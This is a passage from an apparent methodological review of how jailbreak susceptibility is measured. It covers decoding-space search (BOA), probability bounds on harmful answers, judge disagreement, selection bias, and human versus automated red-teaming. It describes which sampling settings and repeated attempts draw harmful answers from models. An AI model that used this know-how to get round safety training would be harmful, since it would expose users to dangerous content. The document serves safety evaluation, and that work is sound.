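Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 prompts from JailbreakBench and from the chemical and biological category of another benchmark, HarmBench. Each search had a ten-minute limit and used ε = 10⁻⁴. They compared BOA with plain sampling and with beam search, a deterministic method that keeps the most probable unfinished answers at each step. They let each of these process as many tokens as BOA had.

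| Model | Settings | Plain sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | p = 0.6, T = 0.9 | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1 | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | p = 0.9, T = 0.6 | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | p = 0.95, k = 20, T = 0.6 | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
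| Llama 3.1 70B | p = 0.9, T = 0.6 | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | p = 0.9, T = 0.6 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

BOA had the highest discovery rate on every model. Its clearest success was on Llama 3.1 8B, where it found harmful answers to 31 prompts, compared with 15 for plain sampling. On Qwen 3, the counts were 27 and 18. On the other six models, its advantage was only three to five prompts. Lin and colleagues report a 79.8% improvement for Llama 2, but this is a gain of only four prompts, from five to nine.

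The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears in the table, because many searches timed out. Lin and colleagues give timeout rates from 41.41% for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.53% for Llama 3.1 8B. That range can't cover all eight models, since the search succeeded on all but six prompts for Vicuna. With unlimited time, the discovery rate could be between 24.2% and 93.8% for the 8B model and between 13.3% and 54.7% for the 70B model. These ranges overlap, so the 70B model might have the higher rate.

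The search timed out more often on the 8B model because that model had more candidate tokens per step, an average of 2.33 compared with 1.77 for the 70B model. Its refusals were also longer, at about 23 tokens compared with 12. If those averages held at every step, a tree as deep as a typical refusal would have about 280 million paths for the 8B model and fewer than a thousand for the 70B model. The search exhausted the possibilities for 58 prompts on the 70B model and for only eight on the 8B model.

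The choice of judge could also have raised the rates. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of the judge model on Llama 2 and kept the one with the highest discovery rate, 70%, compared with 52.6% for a larger model. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones would also produce a high rate. Both figures are far above the 7.0% in the main test, so the trial must have used different conditions. The rates seem to come from only about 20 prompts.

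BOA can also search for answers to prompts that another attack has already rewritten. With one set of these prompts, Llama 3.1 gave harmful greedy answers to 25.0%, and BOA found harmful answers to 39.1%. With another set, on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that greedy tests severely underestimate these attacks. However, the comparison is between a single answer and ten minutes of searching, so it shows what other answers the configuration allows but not how often a user would see them.

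### Top-k against top-p

Using Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues compared the default settings with two other top-p configurations, p = 0.8 and p = 0.9 at T = 1, and with top-k sampling at k = 5, 10 and 20. The discovery rate was above 90% for every k, compared with 24.2% under the default, because top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens even when the model strongly favours one. (A model with latent adversarial training, a defence, was a notable exception, with 2.34% at k = 5.)

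Even five candidates per step were enough, so the result doesn't depend on allowing very unlikely tokens. But this result is for top-k used alone. The Gemma and Qwen configurations in the table combine top-k with top-p, which removes most of the unlikely tokens that top-k would have kept.

The same ε also sets a different cut-off under different configurations. Suppose each token of a typical answer has a probability of 0.8 under one configuration and 0.6 under another. After 20 tokens, the answer's probability is about 1% under the first and 0.004% under the second. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the cut-off is about one in 900,000 under the first and one in 270 million under the second. A configuration that spreads probability more widely therefore gets a lower cut-off as well as a larger tree. Both make it easier to find an unsafe answer, and the published rates don't separate their effects.

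Lin and colleagues see the 30 prompts that resisted the search only under the default settings as a sign that safety training overfits to those settings, but their other results suggest that for some prompts the difference between top-p and top-k matters more. Each top-k configuration had a rate above 90%, which means it missed at most 12 prompts. Of the 97 prompts that resisted the search under the default, at least 61 therefore gave way under all three top-k configurations. If the count of 30 covers the same six configurations, at least 31 of these 61 prompts also resisted under another top-p configuration, so their resistance was not specific to the default settings.

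### Whether a harmful answer exists and how often one appears

The cut-off probability for one exact harmful answer is ε times the probability of a typical answer. Lin and colleagues are therefore wrong in general to explain ε = 10⁻⁴ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. If a typical answer has a probability of 0.01, the cut-off is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million. For a 200-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.9, the cut-off is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

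That makes harmful answers sound rarer than they may be, because the threshold applies to one exact wording. Two harmful answers that differ by a comma count separately, and a user could get either. The frequency of harmful answers depends on their total probability,

H = Σ Pr_D(r | M, p), summed over all answers r with J(p, r) = 1

A hundred different harmful answers at one in a million each would produce Lin and colleagues' once in 10,000. In principle, the oracle can even rank two prompts the wrong way round. Take a cut-off of one in a million and two invented prompts:

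| | Harmful answers | Probability of each | Total, H | Outcome of a complete search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500,000 | Found |
| Prompt B | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 40 | Exhausted |

The model answers prompt B harmfully 12,500 times as often as prompt A, but only prompt A adds to the discovery rate.

The average of H over a set of prompts is the share of harmful answers an evaluator should expect when drawing one random answer per prompt. BOA's discovery rates give no upper bound on this average and almost no lower bound. They also depend heavily on the threshold, rising on Llama 3.1 8B from 12.5% with ε = 1 to 24.2% with ε = 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% with ε = 10⁻⁸. The last figure may be too low, because a looser threshold leaves more branches to search in the same ten minutes.

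A harmless example shows how the probabilities of similar outputs add up. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the book's exact words, and chances of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two nearly identical versions. These three continuations alone add up to 35.8%.

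To measure H, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also search the tree of possible answers in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Their program continues after the first harmful answer and adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers it finds. However poor the search, this sum can never exceed H, so it is a guaranteed lower bound. They also assume that an answer stays harmful once any part of it is, which lets the program count every possible continuation of an unfinished harmful answer at once.

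The next table shows their results for one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, with k = 10 and a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. The last column gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval from plain sampling, which produced no harmful answers.

| Temperature | Lower bound on H from the search | Upper limit on H from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
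| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

The search found harmful answers at all five temperatures, so a yes-or-no result would not show how enormously their probabilities differ. If a service received this request a billion times a day, the answers found at T = 0.2 would appear about once in seven million years, and those found at T = 0.8 about 600 times a day. The true rates could be much higher, since the upper bound is more than 80,000 times the lower bound at every temperature. The judge was also crude, because it labelled an answer harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would count.

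Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used a similar sum to compare models. Their method keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a limit, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers in the remaining tree. None of their four models gave a harmful greedy answer to any of 100 harmful requests, but the harmful share of probability was 0.4% for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and 21.1% for Mistral 7B. When the requests were wrapped in 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled repeatedly, these three models each gave at least one harmful answer to every request. The harmful share under the worst template was about 91% for both Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. Of the three, Mistral therefore had by far the largest harmful share without an attack and the smallest with one, a difference that neither the greedy answers nor the repeated-sampling success rate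 showed.

This method's weakness is that it discards tokens. If the tree keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step, it is guaranteed to contain only about 12% of the total after 20 steps, and limiting the number of branches can reduce this further. The sums are therefore also lower bounds.

To estimate H itself, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for the difference:

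Ĥ = (1/k) × Σ [Pr_target(r_i) / Pr_unsafe(r_i)] × J(p, r_i)

If the unsafe version produces a harmful answer 1% of the time and the real model produces it one time in a million, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

Very small values of H can matter when a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may seem safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. If a million requests a day each have an H of one in a million, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. But H is specific to one exact prompt and one configuration. Angell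 and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, not meant as an attack, could change H by several orders of magnitude.

### What a search without a result shows

A timeout means BOA found no qualifying answer among those it examined in ten minutes, on that hardware and in the order set by its scores. Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for finding failures and warn that a timeout doesn't prove safety. A timeout also doesn't suggest a hidden weakness.

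When BOA finds no harmful answers, it is hard to say how low H must be. Ten harmless answers in the first phase would only rule out values of H above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The thousands of answers from the second phase don't lower that limit in any simple way, because BOA picks their openings evenly instead of by probability. Plain sampling is worse at finding rare harmful answers but easier to interpret when it finds none. After n harmless answers in a row, H is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 harmless answers give a limit of 0.1%.

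When BOA exhausts the possibilities, the result is stronger, but still weaker than the formal definition implies. The published algorithm drops an unfinished answer as soon as its probability is below the threshold for its current length. Because the threshold falls with length, a dropped answer might have qualified later. Suppose typical tokens have a probability of 90%, and a harmful answer opens with a token at 0.005% and continues with tokens at 95% each. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the first threshold is 0.009%, so BOA drops the answer at once. By the twentieth token, the answer's probability would have been 0.0019%, above the threshold of 0.0012%. One would expect an unlikely opening followed by predictable text from a model whose safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

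A search that stops early can still bound H if it tracks how much probability it hasn't explored. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this. At any moment, H is at least the total probability of the harmful answers found so far, and at most that total plus the unexplored probability. If the program has confirmed 60% of the probability as harmless and 1% as harmful, H is between 1% and 40%.

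BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer, which narrows this range quickly. On 300 prompts meant to draw toxic text from Qwen3-4B, it placed the average probability of a toxic answer between 9.2% and 31.6%. A sampling method with the same limit on model runs gave a wider range, 0.3% to 34.6%.

BOA instead starts with the branches that look most likely to become harmful, even if they are improbable, so it should find harmful examples sooner but leave more of the probability unexplored. It could still report a range like BEAVER's when it times out, since it already computes the probability of every branch it has queued or dropped. If the search runs out of branches to explore, the total probability of those it dropped would show whether a case like prompt B was possible.

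Such ranges would often be wide. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of paths grows quickly beyond that. They also covered only sampling at temperature 1, so their published bounds can't show whether one decoding configuration is safer than another.

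## Telling a real weakness from an artefact of the search

A search over decoding settings tries many configurations and keeps the ones that look worst, so its results can mislead even when the program works as intended. An answer flagged as harmful may be a rare sample, or a harmless answer that the judge mislabelled. A setting may look safe only because it produces gibberish, and the setting with the highest rate of harmful answers may rank first by chance.

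### Random variation between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a refusal depends on chance. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each. This gave 20 answers per prompt and model, or 70,080 in all. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. If n_c of a prompt's 20 answers have the label c, the prompt's stability index is

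SSI = max_c(n_c) / 20

On average, 24.9% of prompts had a label that changed at least once, ranging from 18.4% on Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% on Qwen 3 8B. One request for copyrighted text drew 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 0.55.

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. If partial answers count as refusals, the average falls to 11.4%. The type of request also matters. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% had an index below 0.8, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. A prompt set without copyright requests should therefore produce fewer changes.

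The next table shows the share of prompts whose label changed among the five seeds at a single temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it also shows how often the label from one answer, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five.

| Temperature | Labels that changed, four models | One answer matches | Three answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9–12.0% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
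| 0.3 | 9.9–17.6% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3–20.1% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 12.6–23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when an evaluation mixes temperatures. These numbers are somewhat too low, because the majority label treated as correct comes from the same few answers. They are also meant only for finding a prompt's usual label, and finding rare harmful answers takes many more attempts.

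Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable, probably because of rounding differences on the graphics processor. At temperature 0, Llama produced the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. An evaluator comparing two settings at temperature 0 should therefore run one of them twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

### Judges that disagree

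Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Since most answers were refusals, the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as it actually did. With p_e at 71.2%, kappa is 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

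Agreement was much weaker on compliance, the label that matters most to a search. The Llama judge labelled 1,955 answers as fully compliant and the Claude judge 2,915. Both judges gave that label to only 1,417 answers, which is 41% of those that either judge labelled fully compliant. The harmful rate would be 5.6% with the Llama judge and 8.3% with the Claude judge, and Larsen had no human labels to show which was closer to the truth. The Claude judge also gave different labels to 3.6% of the pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5.

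*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The people called about 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. In the table, precision is the share of the answers flagged by a judge that the people also called harmful, and recall is the share of the answers the people called harmful that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two.

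| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same answers give a harmful rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier, because the answers come from the set that its developers built to validate it. The other three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Larger judges may do better, but a published harmful rate means little unless the researchers have checked the judge's verdicts against human ones.

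Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier on these answers, where it turns 53% into 44%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so it doesn't carry over to a safer configuration. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more general relation. If α is the true harmful rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

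expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The HarmBench classifier's FPR in Gao's test was about 16%. If the same error rates held for a configuration with a true harmful rate of 1%, the reported rate would be about 17%, and multiplying by 83.5% would still leave 14%. Solving the equation for α gives the right answer:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In practice the classifier would probably make fewer mistakes on such a configuration, since plain refusals are easy to recognise.

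The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the configurations being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true harmful rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss harm in the first system and to flag harmless answers in the second. The same could happen with two decoding orders if one produces messier text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one calibration for several models without justification. For a search over settings, people should label a sample of answers from each configuration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the confidence interval should reflect the limited size of both the labelled sample and the test.

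The answers that a search returns are also harder to judge than average. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests, compared with 90% of the answers in Gao's test, probably mainly because Schwinn and colleagues' filter had removed the easy refusals. Judges do better than chance on answers overall, but they may well do little better than chance on the ones a search presents as successes.

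By the counts in the paper, people found only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, harmful. (The text reverses the percentages, but its statement that the numbers fall as harmfulness rises fits the counts.) Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Broken text that counts as safe

Judges usually label gibberish as harmless, so a setting that ruins a model's text also lowers its harmful rate. Jeung and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Dream. The table shows Dream's harmful rates under three attacks. Two of them, PAIR and ReNeLLM, rewrite the prompt, and the third places fixed text around gaps in the answer.

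| Decoding order | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Fixed text around gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 19.4% | 49.4% | 87.5% |
| Highest confidence | 11.3% | 40.6% | 84.4% |
| Right-to-left | 0.6% | 0.0% | 85.0% |

In the first two columns, Dream scores as almost perfectly safe under right-to-left decoding, but Jeung and colleagues explain that the model mostly produced end-of-text tokens in these tests. Once the attack supplied part of the answer, right-to-left decoding was as unsafe as the other orders.

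The end-of-text padding that spoiled LLaDA's mathematics score without blocks can make long answers fail in a similar way. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Rainbow Padding* that the problem gets worse as the allowed length grows, and that each end-of-text token makes another one more likely at the positions before it. They trained the base version of LLaDA with the usual padding and gave it 1,024 positions without blocks. Its answers to competition mathematics problems averaged 1.4 tokens, and 0.9% were correct. Dividing the same space into 16 blocks raised these figures to 305 tokens and 25.7%. Without blocks, the model would have appeared very safe in a safety test because it wrote almost nothing.

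In TrustLDM, the 1,024-token answers also had 16 blocks, so the broken text at that length was probably repetitive or meaningless rather than empty. Mo and colleagues also attribute the particularly low harmful rates under random decoding order to poor text. High temperatures may have the same effect in autoregressive models. In Larsen's data, labels changed most often at temperature 1, yet full compliance was rarest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the answers had become less coherent.

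Broken text can also raise the measured rate of harmful answers. In a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, the judge flagged as harmful some answers that contained only end-of-text or unknown-word tokens, and the team had to filter them out.

The harmful rate should therefore be reported with a measure of answer quality. One option is to classify the answers to harmful prompts as harmful, readable but harmless, or broken. Suppose configuration A gives 30 harmful answers and 70 refusals, while B gives 15 harmful answers, 15 refusals and 70 broken answers. B has half the harmful rate of A (15% against 30%), but half of its readable answers are harmful. The rate among readable answers can also mislead, because the broken answers might mostly have been refusals if the text had been coherent, so it should be reported alongside the overall rate.

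An evaluator should also run harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, under every configuration. An empty answer can be a deliberate refusal, since the A2D training designed by Jeung and colleagues teaches a model to refuse by producing end-of-text tokens. A model trained this way will still answer harmless questions, so empty answers to those questions indicate that decoding has broken down.

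### The worst of many attempts

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If a search tries 18 configurations on a prompt and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. Over many prompts, the search would report a discovery rate of about 30% for a safe model.

Real failures add up in the same way. If each answer has a true 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 100 answers will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, though someone who asks once faces only a 1% risk.

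In Schwinn and colleagues' data, Best-of-N gained the most from such false alarms. This attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt with small random changes to the wording. On one model, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The team advises collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, ten independent ones will include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. But a judge that misclassifies one answer to a prompt will often misclassify similar ones, so all ten flagged answers may be false alarms for the same reason.

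In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an early search over decoding settings. Their method, Generation Exploitation, drew eight answers under each of 49 configurations and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful of the 392. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an attack that optimises text added to the prompt. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the attack with optimised text was allowed only one answer per prompt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

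Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to find out how much the settings contributed. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under every configuration. About 20% of individual answers were harmful under almost every configuration; the exceptions were at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

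These results are compatible because the average risk can stay the same while spreading to more prompts. If 20 prompts out of 100 always draw a harmful answer and the other 80 never do, the harmful rate is 20%, and so is the discovery rate after 49 attempts. If all 100 prompts have a 20% chance each time, the harmful rate is still 20%, but the discovery rate is nearly 100%. In the experiment, higher temperatures lowered the risk for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. The settings therefore made little difference to someone who asks once but a large difference to someone who keeps trying. This need not hold for diffusion models, where changing the decoding order raised Dream's harmful rate from 32% to 98% with one answer per prompt.

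Repeated sampling is a strong baseline. With 50 answers per prompt at temperature 2, Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one flagged answer from Llama 2 7B for 83% of 160 prompts. In the study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Both figures overstate the danger because some of the prompts are harmless. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten prompts about political activities asks for something that clearly breaks the relevant policy.

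Choosing the worst configuration also biases its measured harmful rate upward. If 18 configurations all have a true harmful rate of 50% and an evaluator tests each on 50 prompts, the highest measured rate will be about 63% on average, assuming independent results. On new prompts, that configuration would average 50%. Testing every configuration on the same prompts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

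### Confirming a finding

A sound test separates the search from the measurement:

1. Before the search, the evaluator chooses the judge, the budget and the default configuration, and sets some prompts aside.
2. The default settings get as many judged answers as the search does. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they gave plain sampling the same number of tokens as BOA. At temperature 0 more samples would mostly repeat the same answer, so the default settings should instead get as many rewritten contexts as the search.
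3. The evaluator runs the winning configuration and the default on the prompts set aside, with new random seeds and no further adjustments.
4. People who don't know which configuration produced which answer read a sample from both. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as harmless, since otherwise nobody can tell how much harm the judge missed.
5. Both configurations also complete a set of harmless tasks.

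McNemar's exact test compares the winning configuration with the default using only the prompts on which their labels differ, because only those prompts help to show which is worse. Suppose that, out of 200 new prompts, 18 draw a harmful answer only under the winning configuration and 4 only under the default. The difference in harmful rates is 7 percentage points. If the configurations were equally safe, each of these 22 prompts would be equally likely to draw its harmful answer under either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

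If a search picks separate settings for each prompt, the evaluator should repeat the same prompt and settings with new seeds, because new prompts can't confirm the result. If none of 20 new answers is harmful, the chance of a harmful answer with that prompt and those settings is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. But if a person has confirmed that the original answer was harmful, the model did produce a harmful answer, even if it refuses in every repeat.

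The results should then appear as separate figures.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Whose risk it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Default harmful rate | One answer per prompt under the default settings | An ordinary user |
| Average harmful rate | Mean of the harmful rates over a stated list of configurations | A user with unknown settings |
| Worst-case harmful rate | The winning configuration on new prompts | A user who happens to run the least safe settings |
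| Discovery rate | Share of prompts with a confirmed harmful answer within a stated budget | An attacker who keeps trying |

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) makes a similar distinction for attacks on prompts, using one score that averages over several sampled answers and another that takes the most harmful one. The average over configurations is only meaningful alongside the list of configurations, because adding settings that produce broken text lowers the average.

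### Showing that a setting makes no difference

Evaluators sometimes want to show that a setting doesn't affect safety, so that they can leave it out of the search. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will miss most differences. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) demonstrates a better approach on speculative decoding, a technique for faster text generation.

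In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the large target model checks them. A draft model with poor safety training might conceivably push harmful tokens past this check. Kadadekar ran the same prompts with and without the draft model and applied three tests:

1. The two outputs should be identical, character for character. The strongest rating requires this for 99.5% of prompts.
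2. The safety rates should be equivalent within 3 percentage points. The test has to reject both the possibility that the rate is at least 3 points higher and the possibility that it is at least 3 points lower. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −3 and +3.
3. The effect size, h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, should be smaller than 0.1 in either direction. This measure gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 3% gives 0.15 and fails, while a rise from 49% to 51% gives 0.04 and passes.

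The second test requires evidence of equality instead of assuming it. When equal numbers of labels change in each direction, the observed difference is zero, but the result still depends on the sample size. If 10 labels out of 500 change, the interval is about ±1 point and the setting passes. If 2 out of 50 change, the interval is nearly ±5 points and the setting fails.

In the main experiment, 90.7% of 2,859 pairs of outputs were identical. Rounding explains the differences in the other 267, only ten of which changed the safety label. Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. The speculative system produced exactly the same text with either draft model on all 4,006 samples. The design should ensure this at temperature 0, where the target model accepts only tokens that match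 its own first choice. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because checking that texts are identical requires neither statistics nor a judge.

The evidence is weaker for a change of number format, which left only 36% to 53% of the outputs identical. One safety rate moved by 2.7 points, which the paper lists as passing the 3-point test. Passing would require a standard error below 0.2 points, but with at most 840 responses per model pair on that task, it can't be much less than 0.6. The result rules out a large effect but doesn't show equivalence. Kadadekar chose the 0.1 cut-off after seeing the data, and recommends that others use 0.2 until someone checks it on independent data.

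A separate run used a 70-billion-parameter target model but had no matching run without the draft model. Kadadekar rightly does not count it as a pass, because without that comparison a normal-looking refusal rate can't show that the setting changed nothing. The findings apply only to temperature 0 and two model families.

The same tests could show whether two decoding orders, such as highest confidence and largest margin on LLaDA, are interchangeable. If 5% of labels change between the orders and the true difference is zero, an evaluator needs about 600 prompts for a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points, but TrustLDM's AdvBench set has only 50.

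## Automated search compared with probing by people

People have to read a sample of the answers an automated search flags before they can trust its results. They can also search by hand, trying something, reading the answer and following up whatever looks promising. Deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming, whether people or programs do it.

The studies that compare people with programs all measure which is better at finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. None of them tests which is better at finding dangerous decoding settings, so any conclusion about settings has to be inferred from the results on prompts, which apply only in part.

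### Success rates on a public platform

The largest comparison uses data from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode. In most of its challenges, the user must get a language model to reveal a secret that it has instructions to protect. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from a program, and the platform supplies sample code for the second method. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 requests that 1,674 users sent to 30 challenges over 400 days.

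The team used the logs to work out which sessions were automated. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer requests. A trained classifier and two language models sorted the less obvious cases. The table shows how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it.

| Approach | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
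|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Purely automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid (manual and automated sessions) | 187 | 63.1% |

Few people automated their attacks. Mulla and colleagues describe 5.2% as the share of users in one place and the share of attacks in another, but the number matches the share of user–challenge pairs that involved automation (347 of about 6,630).

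Any tendency of automated users to pick easier challenges explains little of the gap. The paper lists success rates for each challenge, and automation did better on 25 of the 30. Reweighting the manual rates to match the automated users' mix of challenges gives an overall manual success rate of about 48%, almost exactly the actual rate. Two challenges that no manual user solved account for part of the difference between the groups. Without them, the reweighted manual rate is about 54% and the automated rate about 72%.

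Skill is harder to rule out because Mulla and colleagues did not measure it. Someone who writes a program to attack a language model probably has more experience than the average visitor, and 41.1% of all users never solved anything. Comparing the same users' manual and automated attempts would help separate skill from method, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The labelling also biases the comparison towards automation. Very short sessions counted as manual, so the manual group includes everyone who tried a few times and gave up. The median user sent only 18 requests in total. On average, 1.97% of requests succeeded. If requests were independent and each had that chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 18% in ten requests and 86% in a hundred, whether a person or a program wrote them.

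Persistence is an advantage of automation. One script failed 613 times before it obtained the secret, and few people would have continued that long. But the size of this advantage is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 requests per automated session, which would make about 410,000 requests in the 868 automated sessions, nearly twice the total in the data.

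The lower success rate of hybrid users doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because these users have more of the hard cases. A user whose first script works has no reason to try anything else, while one who is stuck may switch methods several times.

Manual solvers were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this is partly a selection effect, because people rarely write programs for puzzles they can solve by hand in five minutes. They suggest that people supply creative ideas and programs explore variations. The advice is sensible, but their timing data hardly support it. Manual solvers were 6.7 times faster on one challenge that they class as systematic exploration, where programs should do best.

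### Many people against one search

By contrast, people outperformed automated search in a competition with more than 500 participants. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the participants' results with those of an automated search on 29 scenarios, which paired several models with several defences. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

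Nasr and colleagues also explain why it is hard to make such comparisons fair. Participants in an open contest range from experts to beginners, so their average understates what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts is also misleading, because a person may think for several minutes before each one, while a program can easily make hundreds.

The comparison was between hundreds of people and a single run of the search per scenario. As with repeated sampling, at least one of so many attempts is likely to succeed, even if each person has only a small chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would also do much better with repeated runs, since its results varied widely between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

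Comparing what automated search and human testers find for the same money would help developers. At a wage of $60 an hour, one minute of a person's time costs a dollar. At the price of Mercury Edit 2, a dollar buys about 2,600 answers of 512 tokens each. Judging the answers costs extra, but even so, people can compete on cost only if they need far fewer attempts.

### How laboratories and institutes divide the work

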